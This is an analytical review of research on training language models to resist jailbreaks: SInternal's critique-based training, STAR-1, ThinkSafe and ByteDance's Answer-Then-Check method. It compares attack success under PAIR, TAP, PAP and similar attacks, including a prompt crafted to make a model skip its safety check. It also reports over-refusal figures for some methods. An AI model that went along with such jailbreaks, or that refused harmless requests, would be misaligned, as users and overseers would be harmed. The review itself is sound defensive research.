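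In mathematics the result went slightly the other way. Wang and colleagues got an average score of 55.1% from critiques of the model's own solutions and 57.1% from critiques of solutions by other people and models. A model may gain less from seeing its own mistakes in mathematics because an algebra mistake is the same whoever makes it. Both differences are small, though, and I would not draw a general conclusion from them.

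Removing the critiques reduced safety the most. The 14-billion-parameter model then had to learn only which of two nearly identically worded verdicts to write. Its attack success rate on Fortress rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, close to the untrained model's 52.6%. On StrongREJECT it rose only to 2.9%. Verdicts alone were therefore nearly enough for openly harmful requests but gave little protection against the disguised ones in Fortress.

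This suggests that the reasons are essential, but removing the critiques also removes almost all of the text that the model trains on, which could explain some of the drop. Pairing each answer with a critique of a different answer would keep the amount of text the same and show how much the reasons themselves contribute.

Removing the verdicts hardly changed results on the two jailbreak tests, but it raised attack success on StrongREJECT from 0.6% to 7.3% (from 2 to 23 of the 313 prompts). Zhang and colleagues conclude that critiques help with unfamiliar attacks and that verdicts stabilise performance on familiar requests. It isn't obvious why verdicts would do this, since a critique that describes a link to pirated software already makes the verdict clear. Perhaps the fixed closing sentence trains the model to commit to a decision.

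### What the written rules should contain

Zhang and colleagues also replaced their list of eleven short items with the rules of Llama Guard 4, a later guard model from Meta. These rules define fourteen categories, some with long lists of examples. "Non-violent crimes", for instance, covers fraud, burglary, drug trafficking and hacking. After training with these rules, the 14-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 21.0% on Fortress, compared with 19.2% after training with the short list. On WildJailbreak, the rate was 6.8% with both.

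It also fully answered 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 97.2% for the short-list model. The paper's main results table gives the short-list model 98.0% on the same test, and this 0.8-point discrepancy is larger than the 0.4-point difference between the two specifications.

The two lists cover nearly the same harms, so this experiment tests the wording of the rules more than their content. Claude can also judge harm without a list, and the short list offers its items only as examples that Claude may consider. Much of what the model learns therefore probably comes from Claude's judgement rather than from the list. Researchers could test whether a model adopts the rules it trains with by using two specifications with conflicting rules on something, such as detailed medical advice, and checking whether the resulting models' answers differ accordingly.

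Medical advice is a good candidate because neither list handles it well. Llama Guard 4's rules prohibit all specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and the short list includes "unsafe or specialized advice". Read literally, either list would class a correct answer about the usual dose of a common painkiller as unsafe. If the specification doesn't sensibly define which medical advice is acceptable, the expert model has to judge for itself, and its judgments may vary from one prompt to the next.

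More detailed rules are one way to draw such lines. Another is to give examples of decided cases, much as courts use precedents alongside statutes. Jin and colleagues compared detailed rules with simple rules plus cases. In one of their examples, an instructor wants students to practise attacking a small website that the class hosts. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would lead the model to refuse, but a case can show why the setting matters.

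They first put the guidance in the model's prompt, without any training. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on StrongREJECT requests under PAIR, an adaptive attack (one revised in response to the model's answers).

| Model | No guidance | Detailed rules | Simple rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought 8B | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

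Cases worked better than detailed rules for all three models. But both kinds of guidance made the Llama models much easier to attack than no guidance. Only Deepthought, a reasoning model, became safer. Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest's safe prompts.

Fine-tuning on 500 examples produced the same pattern, but a weaker one. Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 38.0% under PAIR after training on reasoning that cited detailed rules, and 30.5% after training on reasoning based on cases. For Deepthought, the two rates were nearly the same, at 79.9% and 78.6%. Training Deepthought on bare refusals lowered the rate to 51.4%, but also made it refuse harmless requests.

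Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to the version with cases, which lowered Llama 3 8B's rate further, to 20.4%. Because this step changed the training algorithm, the result is little help in deciding how to write a specification.

In their comparison, the version with cases also has much simpler rules. Without a test of simple rules alone, it is unclear whether the cases help or the detailed rules hurt. Their rules also specify which requests a model should refuse, while a specification for verification training has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

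SInternal is close to simple rules plus cases. Its list of rules is short, and each training pair is in effect two decided cases about the same request, with reasons. This may be why Llama Guard 4's longer rules added nothing. If so, a specification for verification training could state briefly what makes an answer harmful and go into detail only on borderline answers, such as fiction, general background information, and refusals that still help. None of these studies tested such a specification.

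One line in SInternal's instructions tells Claude to consider whether the prompt misled the response, and the effect of this line also needs a separate test. It directs Claude's attention to disguised requests, so the resulting critiques may teach the model to look for disguises. The switch to Llama Guard 4's categories seems to have left the line in place.

### What else differs from STAR-1 and SafeChain

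On the jailbreak tests, SInternal lowered attack success further than STAR-1 or SafeChain did when Zhang and colleagues trained the same models on all three. They credit the switch from imitating safe answers to judging answers. But the training sets differ in several other ways:

| | SInternal | STAR-1 | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Critique and verdict | Trace and answer | Trace and answer |
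| Who wrote the target | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 70B model distilled from R1 |
| Source of the answers | The model in training | DeepSeek-R1 | 70B model distilled from R1 |
| Examples | About 6,000 | 1,915 | About 20,000 |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The number of examples is probably the least important of these differences. In STAR-1's own experiments, how the examples were made mattered far more. Wang and colleagues found that using all 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of 1,000 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average attack success rate only from 32.9% to 29.4%. With 1,000 STAR-1 examples, the rate was 16.1%, even when they chose ones with lower quality scores.

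Zhang and colleagues also report that SInternal trained on half of its data was safer than a fine-tuning baseline on WildJailbreak and Fortress. They show this only in a plot and don't name the baseline. Half of SInternal's data is about 3,000 examples, so if the baseline was STAR-1, SInternal still had more training data.

The source of the answers matters more. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned from checks of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, it scored 19.6% on WildJailbreak (lower is better), slightly worse than STAR-1's 18.4%. With the reverse swap, the 7-billion-parameter model's lead over STAR-1 shrank from 8.4 points to 2.4. On Fortress, both models stayed about 6 points ahead of STAR-1 despite the swap. Much of SInternal's advantage on WildJailbreak therefore seems to depend on using training examples sampled from the model itself.

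Lee and colleagues showed with ThinkSafe that refusal training can also use data the model generates itself. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ThinkSafe cut the average failure rate across XSTest and three tests of harmful requests from 19.6% to 4.5%. Comparing SInternal with ThinkSafe on the same prompts would show more clearly whether training a model to judge answers works better than training it to write refusals.

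The STAR-1 models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison are also much weaker than the originals. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak, in per cent:

| Training | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, original models | 12.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| STAR-1, retrained for the comparison | 30.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| SInternal | 21.6 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

The original STAR-1 figures are better than SInternal's for the two smaller models and about the same for the largest. Part of the gap comes from ordinary differences between the experiments. Wang and colleagues trained the original models without the 915 harmless prompts, which makes a model more likely to refuse everything, and each team drew its own random sample of 250 test prompts. The original training also updated all of the model's parameters for five passes through the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues appear to have used LoRA for four,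 and settings that suit SInternal may not suit STAR-1.

The training prompts also differ. SInternal's training set includes all of STAR-1's prompts and 2,000 more from WildJailbreak, which is also the source of one of the tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the SafeChain models only the plain prompts from that dataset, to keep jailbreaks unfamiliar. They don't specify whether SInternal's WildJailbreak prompts were also plain. If some were disguised, SInternal was trained on that kind of attack and the other models weren't.

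Researchers outside the group have used SInternal, but they did not isolate the effect of the checks. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the full pipeline, including the later reinforcement learning, on three models at Huawei. The attack success rate averaged 17.40% over three tests, and fell to 15.05% when they also trained the models on trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

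Training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the trick questions alone, about 99% of which had nothing to do with safety, lowered its failure rate on WildJailbreak from 83% to 72%. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 openly harmful or merely sensitive requests left the rate at 83%. Some of SInternal's benefit might therefore come from general practice in reading critically rather than from learning about safety.

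None of the ablations controls for the difference in teachers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every check, and it may have been a better source of safety reasoning than R1 or the 70-billion-parameter model. Removing the critiques showed that Claude's reasons helped, but they might have helped just as much if they had come before a refusal. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning the models on safe traces and answers that Claude wrote for the same prompts.

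Wang and colleagues did run this kind of comparison in mathematics. GPT-4o wrote critiques for one training set and its own solutions to the same questions for another. The model scored 57.1% after training on the critiques and 50.4% after training on the solutions, so with the same teacher, learning to judge worked better than learning to imitate. But critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker teacher, gave only 52.0%, so changing the teacher made nearly as much difference as changing the task.

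## Why learning to judge answers makes the answers safer

SInternal trains a model to judge answers without training it to write safe ones. For example, the model learns to explain what is wrong with a reply that links to a pirated game. After this training, the model is much more likely to answer safely when a user sends a disguised harmful request, even with no rules attached and no instruction to check anything. This is a little surprising, since people don't generally learn to do something by judging how others do it.

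Zhang and colleagues propose that training makes the model better at judging answers, that the model then begins to consider safety while it reasons about a new request, and that this makes it harder to mislead. To test the middle step, they counted safety checks in reasoning traces.

### Counting safety checks

They showed GPT-4o each attack prompt together with the model's trace and final answer. GPT-4o had to decide whether the reasoning had shifted from doing the task to analysing its safety, and whether the final decision fitted the actual risk. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

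| Training | Traces with a check | Safe when there was a check | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 100.0 | 30.4 |
| STAR-1 | 28.4 | 95.8 | 59.6 |
| SInternal | 50.4 | 99.2 | 78.8 |

SInternal tripled the share of reasoning traces that included a safety check, and nearly all of those traces led to safe answers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has internalised the safety specification.

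But GPT-4o's instructions defined a check loosely. A trace qualified if the model recognised a potential risk or considered possible real-world harm, even if it never assessed a draft answer. In one published example, the prompt asks for a speech promoting eating disorders, framed as part of a screenplay. The SInternal model reasons that such a speech could normalise dangerous behaviour for vulnerable people, and declines. It judges the request without drafting any of the speech, which is also what refusal training teaches models to do. GPT-4o was also given the final answer, so a refusal may have made it more likely to find a check in the trace.

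GPT-4o judged safety more strictly than Llama-Guard, which rated 93.2% of this model's WildJailbreak answers safe, so the 78.8% figure can't be compared with the attack success rates in the main results.

### Safe answers without a visible check

Let $v$ be the share of traces with a check, $c$ the share of those that end in a safe answer, and $s$ the overall share of safe answers. Among responses without a check, the share that are safe is

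$$u = \frac{s - vc}{1 - v}.$$

For SInternal this gives $(0.788 - 0.504 \times 0.992)/0.496$, or about 58%. The figure is 17% for the untrained model and 45% for STAR-1.

The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers if the prompts were the 250 in Zhang and colleagues' WildJailbreak sample:

| Outcome | No training | STAR-1 | SInternal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, safe answer | 40 | 68 | 125 |
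| Check, unsafe answer | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| No check, safe answer | 36 | 81 | 72 |
| No check, unsafe answer | 174 | 98 | 52 |

Visible checks preceded 125 of SInternal's 197 safe answers, or 50 points of its 78.8% safe-answer rate. The other 72 had no visible check.

The extra checks account for between 29% and 59% of the improvement in safety, depending on the order of the calculation. If SInternal had only raised the share of traces with a check, and responses without one had stayed as unsafe as before, overall safety would have risen from 30.4% to about 59%, which is 28.5 of the 48.4 points gained. If the responses without a check had become safer first, the extra checks would have added only about 14 points, because many of the prompts involved would already have received safe answers.

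The unchecked prompts also differ from one model to the next. SInternal presumably checks the requests whose harm is easiest to notice, which would leave harder prompts unchecked, but the unchecked prompts could instead be ones that any model tends to answer harmlessly. If SInternal checks every prompt that the untrained model checked, the untrained model answered at most 36 (29%) of the 124 prompts that SInternal left unchecked safely. SInternal answered 58% of them safely, which would still be at least twice the untrained model's rate.

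SInternal gave 48 more safe answers than STAR-1. This lead was entirely in traces that mention risk, where SInternal gave 57 more safe answers. It gave 9 fewer in traces that don't mention risk.

None of this shows that the checks caused the safe answers. A model that is about to refuse will usually mention the risk, so any training that produces more refusals should also produce more checks. Even the untrained model answered safely every time its trace contained a check.

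### A weaker pattern in the smaller models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count for the two smaller models. The last column below is calculated with the formula above, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Traces with a check | Safe when there was a check | Safe overall | Safe without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 5.0 | 80.0 | 14.8 | 11 |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 16.8 | 100.0 | 44.8 | 34 |
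| 7B | SInternal | 28.0 | 97.1 | 48.4 | 29 |
| 8B | None | 26.8 | 98.5 | 20.8 | – |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 35.2 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 46 |
| 8B | SInternal | 36.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 45 |

The row for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model contains an error. If 26.8% of traces had a check and 98.5% of those ended safely, at least 26.4% of all answers were safe, but the printed total is 20.8%. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the total may come from a different judge. Either way, we can't use the row to work out how much training changed this model.

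SInternal barely beats STAR-1 here. The 7-billion-parameter model checked much more often after SInternal than after STAR-1 but was only 3.6 points safer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.4 points, or one answer in 250. With Llama-Guard as the judge on WildJailbreak, SInternal led by 8.4 and 4.8 points, so the size of the advantage depends a lot on the judge.

These figures also complicate the proposed mechanism, because more checking doesn't require better judging, at least as measured by F1. After SInternal, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models scored almost the same at labelling answers, yet one checked in 36.8% of traces and the other in 50.4%. STAR-1 lowered the labelling scores of all three models, but they still checked more than the untrained models did.

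### Does a check change the outcome?

Ri and colleagues tested directly whether safety reasoning in a trace affects the answer, although they didn't test SInternal. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever a trace switched from one leaning to the other, the researchers cut it just before and just after the switch and generated 100 final answers from each point.

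Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a swing, depending on the model. Most swings, 71% to 92%, made no statistically significant difference to how often the model refused. About three quarters of them happened when at least 95% of the answers were already refusals or at least 95% already complied. The trace might raise a serious concern about the request without changing whether the model refused or complied.

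When a swing had a significant effect, it nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested. So reasoning about safety can change an answer, but it rarely does in these models.

Many of SInternal's checks could likewise describe a decision that the model has already made. The experiment doesn't quite settle this, because a trace that recognises a risk at the start and refuses throughout contains a check but no swing. Researchers could test it by cutting SInternal's 126 checked traces in the same way. If the model refused just as often when the trace was cut before the check, the check would have little to do with the refusal.

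Ri and colleagues also looked for the source of the early signal that let their probes predict refusal from the first token of the reasoning trace. The token itself gave almost no information, and the signal was weak through most of the user's prompt but rose sharply near its end. A refusal can therefore be determined before the model writes any reasoning, which might be how SInternal produces safe answers without a visible check.

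### What the divergence plot measures

As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models' predictions with the original model's at each token of harmful text. Their method follows *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which compares aligned models with their unaligned originals.

Both models receive the same prompt $x$ and the same opening of an output $w$, and each assigns probabilities to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they are identical. *SAVeR²* (2026), which uses the same measure for another safety-training method, gives the average at position $k$ as

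$$\overline{KL}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,w)\in D_k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, w_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, w_{<k})\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the set of examples used at that position.

In shallow alignment, the divergence from the original model is large for the first few tokens and then nearly disappears. The model has learned to open with a refusal, but once the response contains some harmful text, it continues much as the original would. SInternal's divergence stayed higher than the other methods' across token positions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as deeper alignment and greater awareness of harmful content.

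The measure has no direction, though. Suppose the original model is equally likely to continue a harmful passage or break off. A trained model that breaks off with probability 0.9 has a divergence of

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

and a model that continues with probability 0.9 has exactly the same divergence. The attack success rates show that SInternal moved in the safe direction overall, but the plot can't show that the divergence at any given token had anything to do with safety.

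*ShallowDefend* (2026) gives an example of the problem. Its method has a model assess the user's intent before deciding. The aligned and unaligned versions both differ sharply from the original model from the first token onward, because they delay their answer while the original starts answering immediately. Comparing the aligned and unaligned versions with each other is more informative. Their predictions differ during the assessment, most of all around the decision, and then gradually converge.

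SInternal could have a similar problem, since training on thousands of critiques by Claude may have changed how the model writes in general. Measuring the divergence on ordinary text would help rule this out. *SAVeR²* reports high divergence on safety data and very low divergence on general data. Zhang and colleagues show the divergence only on harmful text.

### Judging and solving in mathematics

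Mathematics is a cleaner test of whether learning to judge answers helps a model write them, because a computer can mark the answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning. One version of each model earned rewards for solving problems, and another earned rewards only for correctly judging its own solutions. The judging data contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't beat guessing by always giving the same verdict. Several of these researchers also worked on SInternal, so this study isn't independent support.

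| Model | Training | Average accuracy on six tests (%) | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2 | 1,604 |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5 | 3,273 |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9 | 4,458 |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and gave much shorter responses. No stronger model wrote any of the training text, so imitating an expert can't explain the result.

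However, matching the solvers may not be much of an achievement, because neither kind of training did much to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH500 test when it chose answers by majority vote. It scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on judging.

Chen and colleagues found less transfer in the other direction, from solving to judging. When the models judged solutions by a DeepSeek model, training on solving left the smallest model's accuracy almost unchanged at 46%, while training on judging raised it to 62%. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' claim that safe behaviour doesn't produce an understanding of safety. The gap nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy was 68.8% after training on solving and 69.5% after training on judging.

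Another experiment tested whether the models used their judgement while writing. GPT-4.1 rewrote the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained on judging recovered significantly more often than the original model and the model trained on solving. This kind of evidence would help most in the safety case, because it shows a model catching errors in reasoning already under way.

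The parallel between mathematics and safety is limited. A good way to judge a mathematical answer is to solve the problem and compare, so training on judging may include a lot of practice at solving. But a model can recognise a link to a pirated game as unsafe without working out a better answer.

Critique fine-tuning is closer to SInternal because a stronger model writes the critiques. Wang and colleagues trained models on GPT-4o's critiques of mathematical solutions and checked whether the benefit came from longer training texts. A model trained on critiques about as long as ordinary solutions still scored 55.2%, well above the one trained on GPT-4o's own solutions.

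They also tried having the model critique and revise its work when answering. This consistently did worse than answering directly, because the model missed real errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. Their trained models therefore answer without writing a critique. So training on critiques can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't write critiques while answering and its critiques are too unreliable to be useful.

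### Other explanations for safer answers

If judging and writing share a skill, practice at one should improve the other. But SInternal's results have at least three simpler explanations.

The answers may be safer only because training made the models more cautious, though results on XSTest suggest it added little caution. With SInternal, the share of safe prompts answered in full rose from 95.6% to 98.0% for the largest model and fell by 1.2 and 4 points for the smaller ones. But XSTest can miss large increases in caution. ThinkSafe barely raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's refusals on XSTest. When Ri and colleagues applied ThinkSafe to the same model and tested it on 2,885 harmless prompts from a wider mix of sources, refusals rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. SInternal hasn't been tested on those prompts.

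The models may also have picked up Claude's style. Text that weighs potential harm in a careful tone tends to lead to a refusal, so a model that starts reasoning this way may refuse just because it is continuing the pattern. In the screenplay example, the SInternal model's trace opens with "I need to approach this request carefully". After further reinforcement learning, the trace opens with "Okay, so I just received this request", which sounds much more like a DeepSeek model, and the model still refuses. One pair of traces is weak evidence, but it suggests that the safe behaviour can remain after the style changes.

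The model trained on verdicts alone is also evidence that imitation doesn't fully explain the safety gains, since it learned almost none of Claude's prose and still handled openly harmful requests safely. Its weaker results on disguised requests suggest that Claude's prose may matter more there.

A stronger critic seems to help in mathematics. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares training on a model's own critiques with training on critiques by DeepSeek-R1. Both versions solved 23.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, on the first attempt. After one round of critique and correction, the version trained on its own critiques reached 33.3% and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reached 40.0%. This is a difference of two problems, since the AIME set has only 30.

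Greater attention to harm in the prompt seems to best explain why the model answers safely even without a visible check. SInternal's paired examples make the model read the answers, but the prompt still helps it predict the verdict, because harmless prompts presumably almost never lead to "unsafe" verdicts. Practice at checking could therefore strengthen the signal that Ri and colleagues found at the end of the prompt. The model would then refuse more often without getting any better at judging answers.

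Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on the same prompts with different targets:

| Training target | What it would mean if this worked as well as SInternal |
|---|---|
| Claude's critiques, swapped between the safe and unsafe answers in each pair | Claude's style or general caution is enough |
| Claude's assessment of the prompt, with no answer shown | Attention to the prompt is enough |
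| The model's own critiques, with a reward only for the right verdict | Claude's prose isn't needed |

Researchers should also test all the copies on harmless requests written in the same elaborate style as jailbreaks, since a model that had only become more cautious would refuse many of them.

Attack success rates treat a flat refusal and a useful, harmless answer as equally good, and a model can refuse without understanding answers. Testing on dual-use questions would also reveal more, because a model can answer them safely by including some details and leaving others out. If SInternal taught the model to judge what it writes, the model should choose those details better than one trained to assess only the prompt.

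## Drafting an answer and checking it before replying

SInternal teaches a model to judge answers, but it doesn't make the model judge its own answer when a user sends a request. In a method called Answer-Then-Check, the model drafts an answer in its reasoning trace, assesses the draft, and then either answers or declines. Cao, Xu and colleagues developed the method at the Chinese company ByteDance and described it in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2026), first posted in September 2025. They call their training dataset ReSA.

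They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two ordinary chat models that write no reasoning trace until this training teaches them to.

### What the model writes

The model first drafts a one- to five-sentence summary of the answer it would give if it simply complied. It then writes a fixed sentence: "But wait, let me check if the planning idea is safe." Next, it compares the summary with its safety policy. If the summary passes, the model writes the full answer. If not, it usually writes a one-line refusal. The user sees only the text after the check.

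In one published example, a self-described marketing researcher asked how people have gotten explicit photos past Facebook's filters. The original Llama model listed techniques. The trained model drafted a plan to list similar techniques, found that the plan broke the policy on sexual content, and declined. When another user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, the trained model drafted a summary about wall switches and dimmers, judged it safe, and answered in full.

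### Whether a draft reveals more than the prompt

A jailbreak can hide the user's aim even from a strong reasoning model. Cao and colleagues argue that the aim often becomes obvious once the model tries to answer, because a useful answer has to contain the harmful content.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives this idea some independent support. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response gradually instead of writing it from left to right. These models have internal states for the response before they have written any of it. A simple classifier that read only the prompt's states worked well under PAIR, an adaptive attack, but missed more harmful requests under two other attacks. Under one of those two, the response's states revealed many of the requests that the classifier had missed. The benefit of looking at the response depends on the attack.

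Cao and colleagues' results give some evidence against the idea. One of their comparison methods has Llama-Guard read each finished answer and block the ones it judges unsafe. They tested it with Llama 3.1 on PAIR prompts developed against a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 203 of 313 prompts without the filter and 168 with it. The filter blocked only about a sixth of the unsafe answers, even though it had the full text of each one.

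Llama-Guard was also the judge that counted the 203. As a judge it read each answer next to the plain request, but as a filter it read the answer next to the disguised prompt, as it would have to in real use. So a disguise can still mislead a reader who has the whole answer. (Some of these answers may also be harmless on their own and look unsafe only to someone who knows what the user really wanted.)

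The alternative is to analyze the prompt more closely. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains a model to deduce the intent behind a request before thinking about how to respond. This avoids writing a harmful draft, but the model has to recognize a disguised harmful request from the prompt alone.

### How the researchers built the dataset

Cao and colleagues started with the 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak's training set. They added prompts from three more kinds of jailbreak (PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer), applying each to 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones so that the data would also include harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. They also added 1,000 ordinary exam questions that models tend to refuse.

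Most chat models won't draft answers to harmful requests, so the researchers used Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed refusals from its training data. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered the harmless prompts. Llama-Guard then labelled every answer, and the researchers kept only the harmful prompts with unsafe answers and the harmless prompts with safe answers. The Qwen model summarised the remaining answers.

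Llama 3.3 70B wrote the checks. For a harmful prompt, its instructions named the policy that the summary violated and asked it to explain why. For a harmless one, they stated that the summary violated nothing and asked for the reasons. A last filter removed checks whose reasoning contradicted their conclusion. This left 80,426 examples:

| Prompts | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12,412 | 16,179 |
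| Disguised, from WildJailbreak | 15,050 | 19,822 |
| Disguised with PAIR | 3,359 | 4,003 |
| Disguised with PAP | 3,999 | 4,823 |
| Disguised with GPTFuzzer | 355 | 424 |

ReSA covers a wider range of attacks than SInternal's training data, but its filter keeps only harmful prompts with unsafe drafts and harmless prompts with safe ones. A model could therefore get every verdict right by judging the prompt and ignoring the draft. SInternal's paired answers rule this out for harmful requests.

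The trained model seems to read its drafts at least sometimes. In one published case, it responded to a disguised request about sabotaging an aircraft with a harmless draft in the voice of a pirate, and the draft passed the check. A model that checked only the prompt would presumably have refused.

### Results against jailbreaks

The researchers tested the models on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, both plain and under seven attacks. They report the percentage of safe answers, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns use Llama-Guard as the judge, and the averages cover all eight conditions.

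| Defence | PAIR | TAP | Average | Average, StrongREJECT's judge | Average, HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 42.5 | 50.1 | 58.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-Guard filtering the answers | 50.8 | 65.8 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 87.1 |
| Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak | 32.9 | 60.4 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| STAIR-DPO | 42.2 | 69.3 | 82.0 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuning | 69.7 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
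| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

TAP is an adaptive attack like PAIR, but it was not in the training data. STAIR-DPO is another method that trains a model to reason about safety. StrongREJECT's judge scores each answer instead of labeling it, so its column shows average scores, where 100 means completely harmless.

Llama-Guard filtered the training data and supplied the safety reward in reinforcement learning, so the other two judges are a fairer test of the last row. By both judges' ratings, almost no attacks in that row succeeded. The three judges' ratings differed more for the fine-tuned model. Under PAIR, 69.7% of its answers were safe according to Llama-Guard and 90.1% according to HarmBench's judge, while StrongREJECT's judge gave an average score of 75.7. Under TAP, the three figures were closer, between 84 and 89.

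Some alternatives were safer than the fine-tuned model on some attacks. On ReNeLLM, another adaptive attack absent from its training data, 88.2% of its answers were safe, compared with 93.0% for the original model with the Llama-Guard filter. The corresponding figures for the Qwen model were 84.7% and 91.4%. STAIR-DPO was slightly safer on plain requests and under GPTFuzzer, but it refused 36% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 2.8% for the fine-tuned Answer-Then-Check model.

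The researchers also tried attacks outside the main comparison. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, learns a collection of attack strategies and reuses them. On 100 prompts using this attack, fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's share of safe answers from 54% to 87%, again as judged by Llama-Guard. The attack had learned its strategies against the original Llama model, so it might work better if it learned them against the fine-tuned model.

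In another attack, the user tries to get the model to skip its check. This lowered the fine-tuned Llama model's average over four conditions from 96.3% to 92.7%, and its score on the PAIR prompts developed against GPT-4o-mini from 89.8% to 78.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest rejecting any prompt that contains the special markers used in the model's own reasoning, which should stop the exact version they tested with almost no downside.

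### How much the draft adds

The most informative comparison is with the researchers' own version of deliberative alignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the same prompts, with checks by the same Llama 3.3 model, but these checks assessed the prompt and there was no draft. (This is much simpler than OpenAI's original method.)

| Training | PAIR prompts from GPT-4o-mini | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 64.9 |
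| Check of the prompt | 84.7 | 95.5 |
| Draft, then check of the draft | 89.8 | 96.8 |

Adding the draft gave 16 more safe answers out of 313 on the PAIR prompts and 4 more on PAP. Checking the prompt alone achieved more than 90% of the improvement on both attacks. The draft seems to help, but most of the benefit came from training on these prompts with written safety reasoning. Both attacks were in the training data, so a draft might matter more for unfamiliar attacks, where the model has not learned to recognise the disguise.

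Cao and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on only the 63,000 ReSA examples from WildJailbreak. On average, 75.5% of its answers were safe, compared with 64.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples and 89.5% after training on the full ReSA set. Including more kinds of attack therefore helped at least as much as changing the format. It also helped against TAP, an unfamiliar attack, where the share of safe answers rose from 74.4% to 85.6%.

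Under the GPTFuzzer attack, 69.3% of the WildJailbreak-only version's answers were safe, compared with 99.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. This contradicts the paper's description of the WildJailbreak-only version as consistently better. Learning simply to refuse can evidently work very well against some attacks.

The method needs little data. After training on 500 randomly chosen examples, the Qwen model averaged 89% safe answers across plain requests and three attacks, compared with 94% for the full dataset and 49% before training. Even 100 examples gave 88%. The researchers made 15 passes over these small sets instead of two. A set of 500 would include only about 21 harmful PAIR prompts and 25 harmful PAP prompts, so the model probably didn't memorise many disguises. This fits the view that the model could already recognise much of the harm and needed training to use that ability.

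However, the comparison leaves out the attacks adapted to each model, and the 500-example model still gave unsafe answers 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the full version.

Cao and colleagues say that prompting alone can't replace this training. When instructed to reflect on safety, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 76.0% and 80.2% on the PAIR prompts and PAP, below the fine-tuned Llama model's 93.3%. But the researchers told the models to check whether the user's input violated policy and didn't tell them to draft an answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a strong model could do Answer-Then-Check from instructions alone.

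### Supportive replies about self-harm

A filter that only blocks answers can't offer help to someone who may be in danger. The researchers therefore had a model write replacements for the standard refusal in 524 training examples about self-harm. When a request was disguised, they showed this model the original, undisguised request so that it could respond to the real concern.

In a demonstration on ByteDance Seed's project page, *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a user describes a scene for a crime novel. The trained model declines to give instructions, offers to help convey the character's despair in other ways, and recommends that anyone who is struggling contact a mental health professional or a crisis line.

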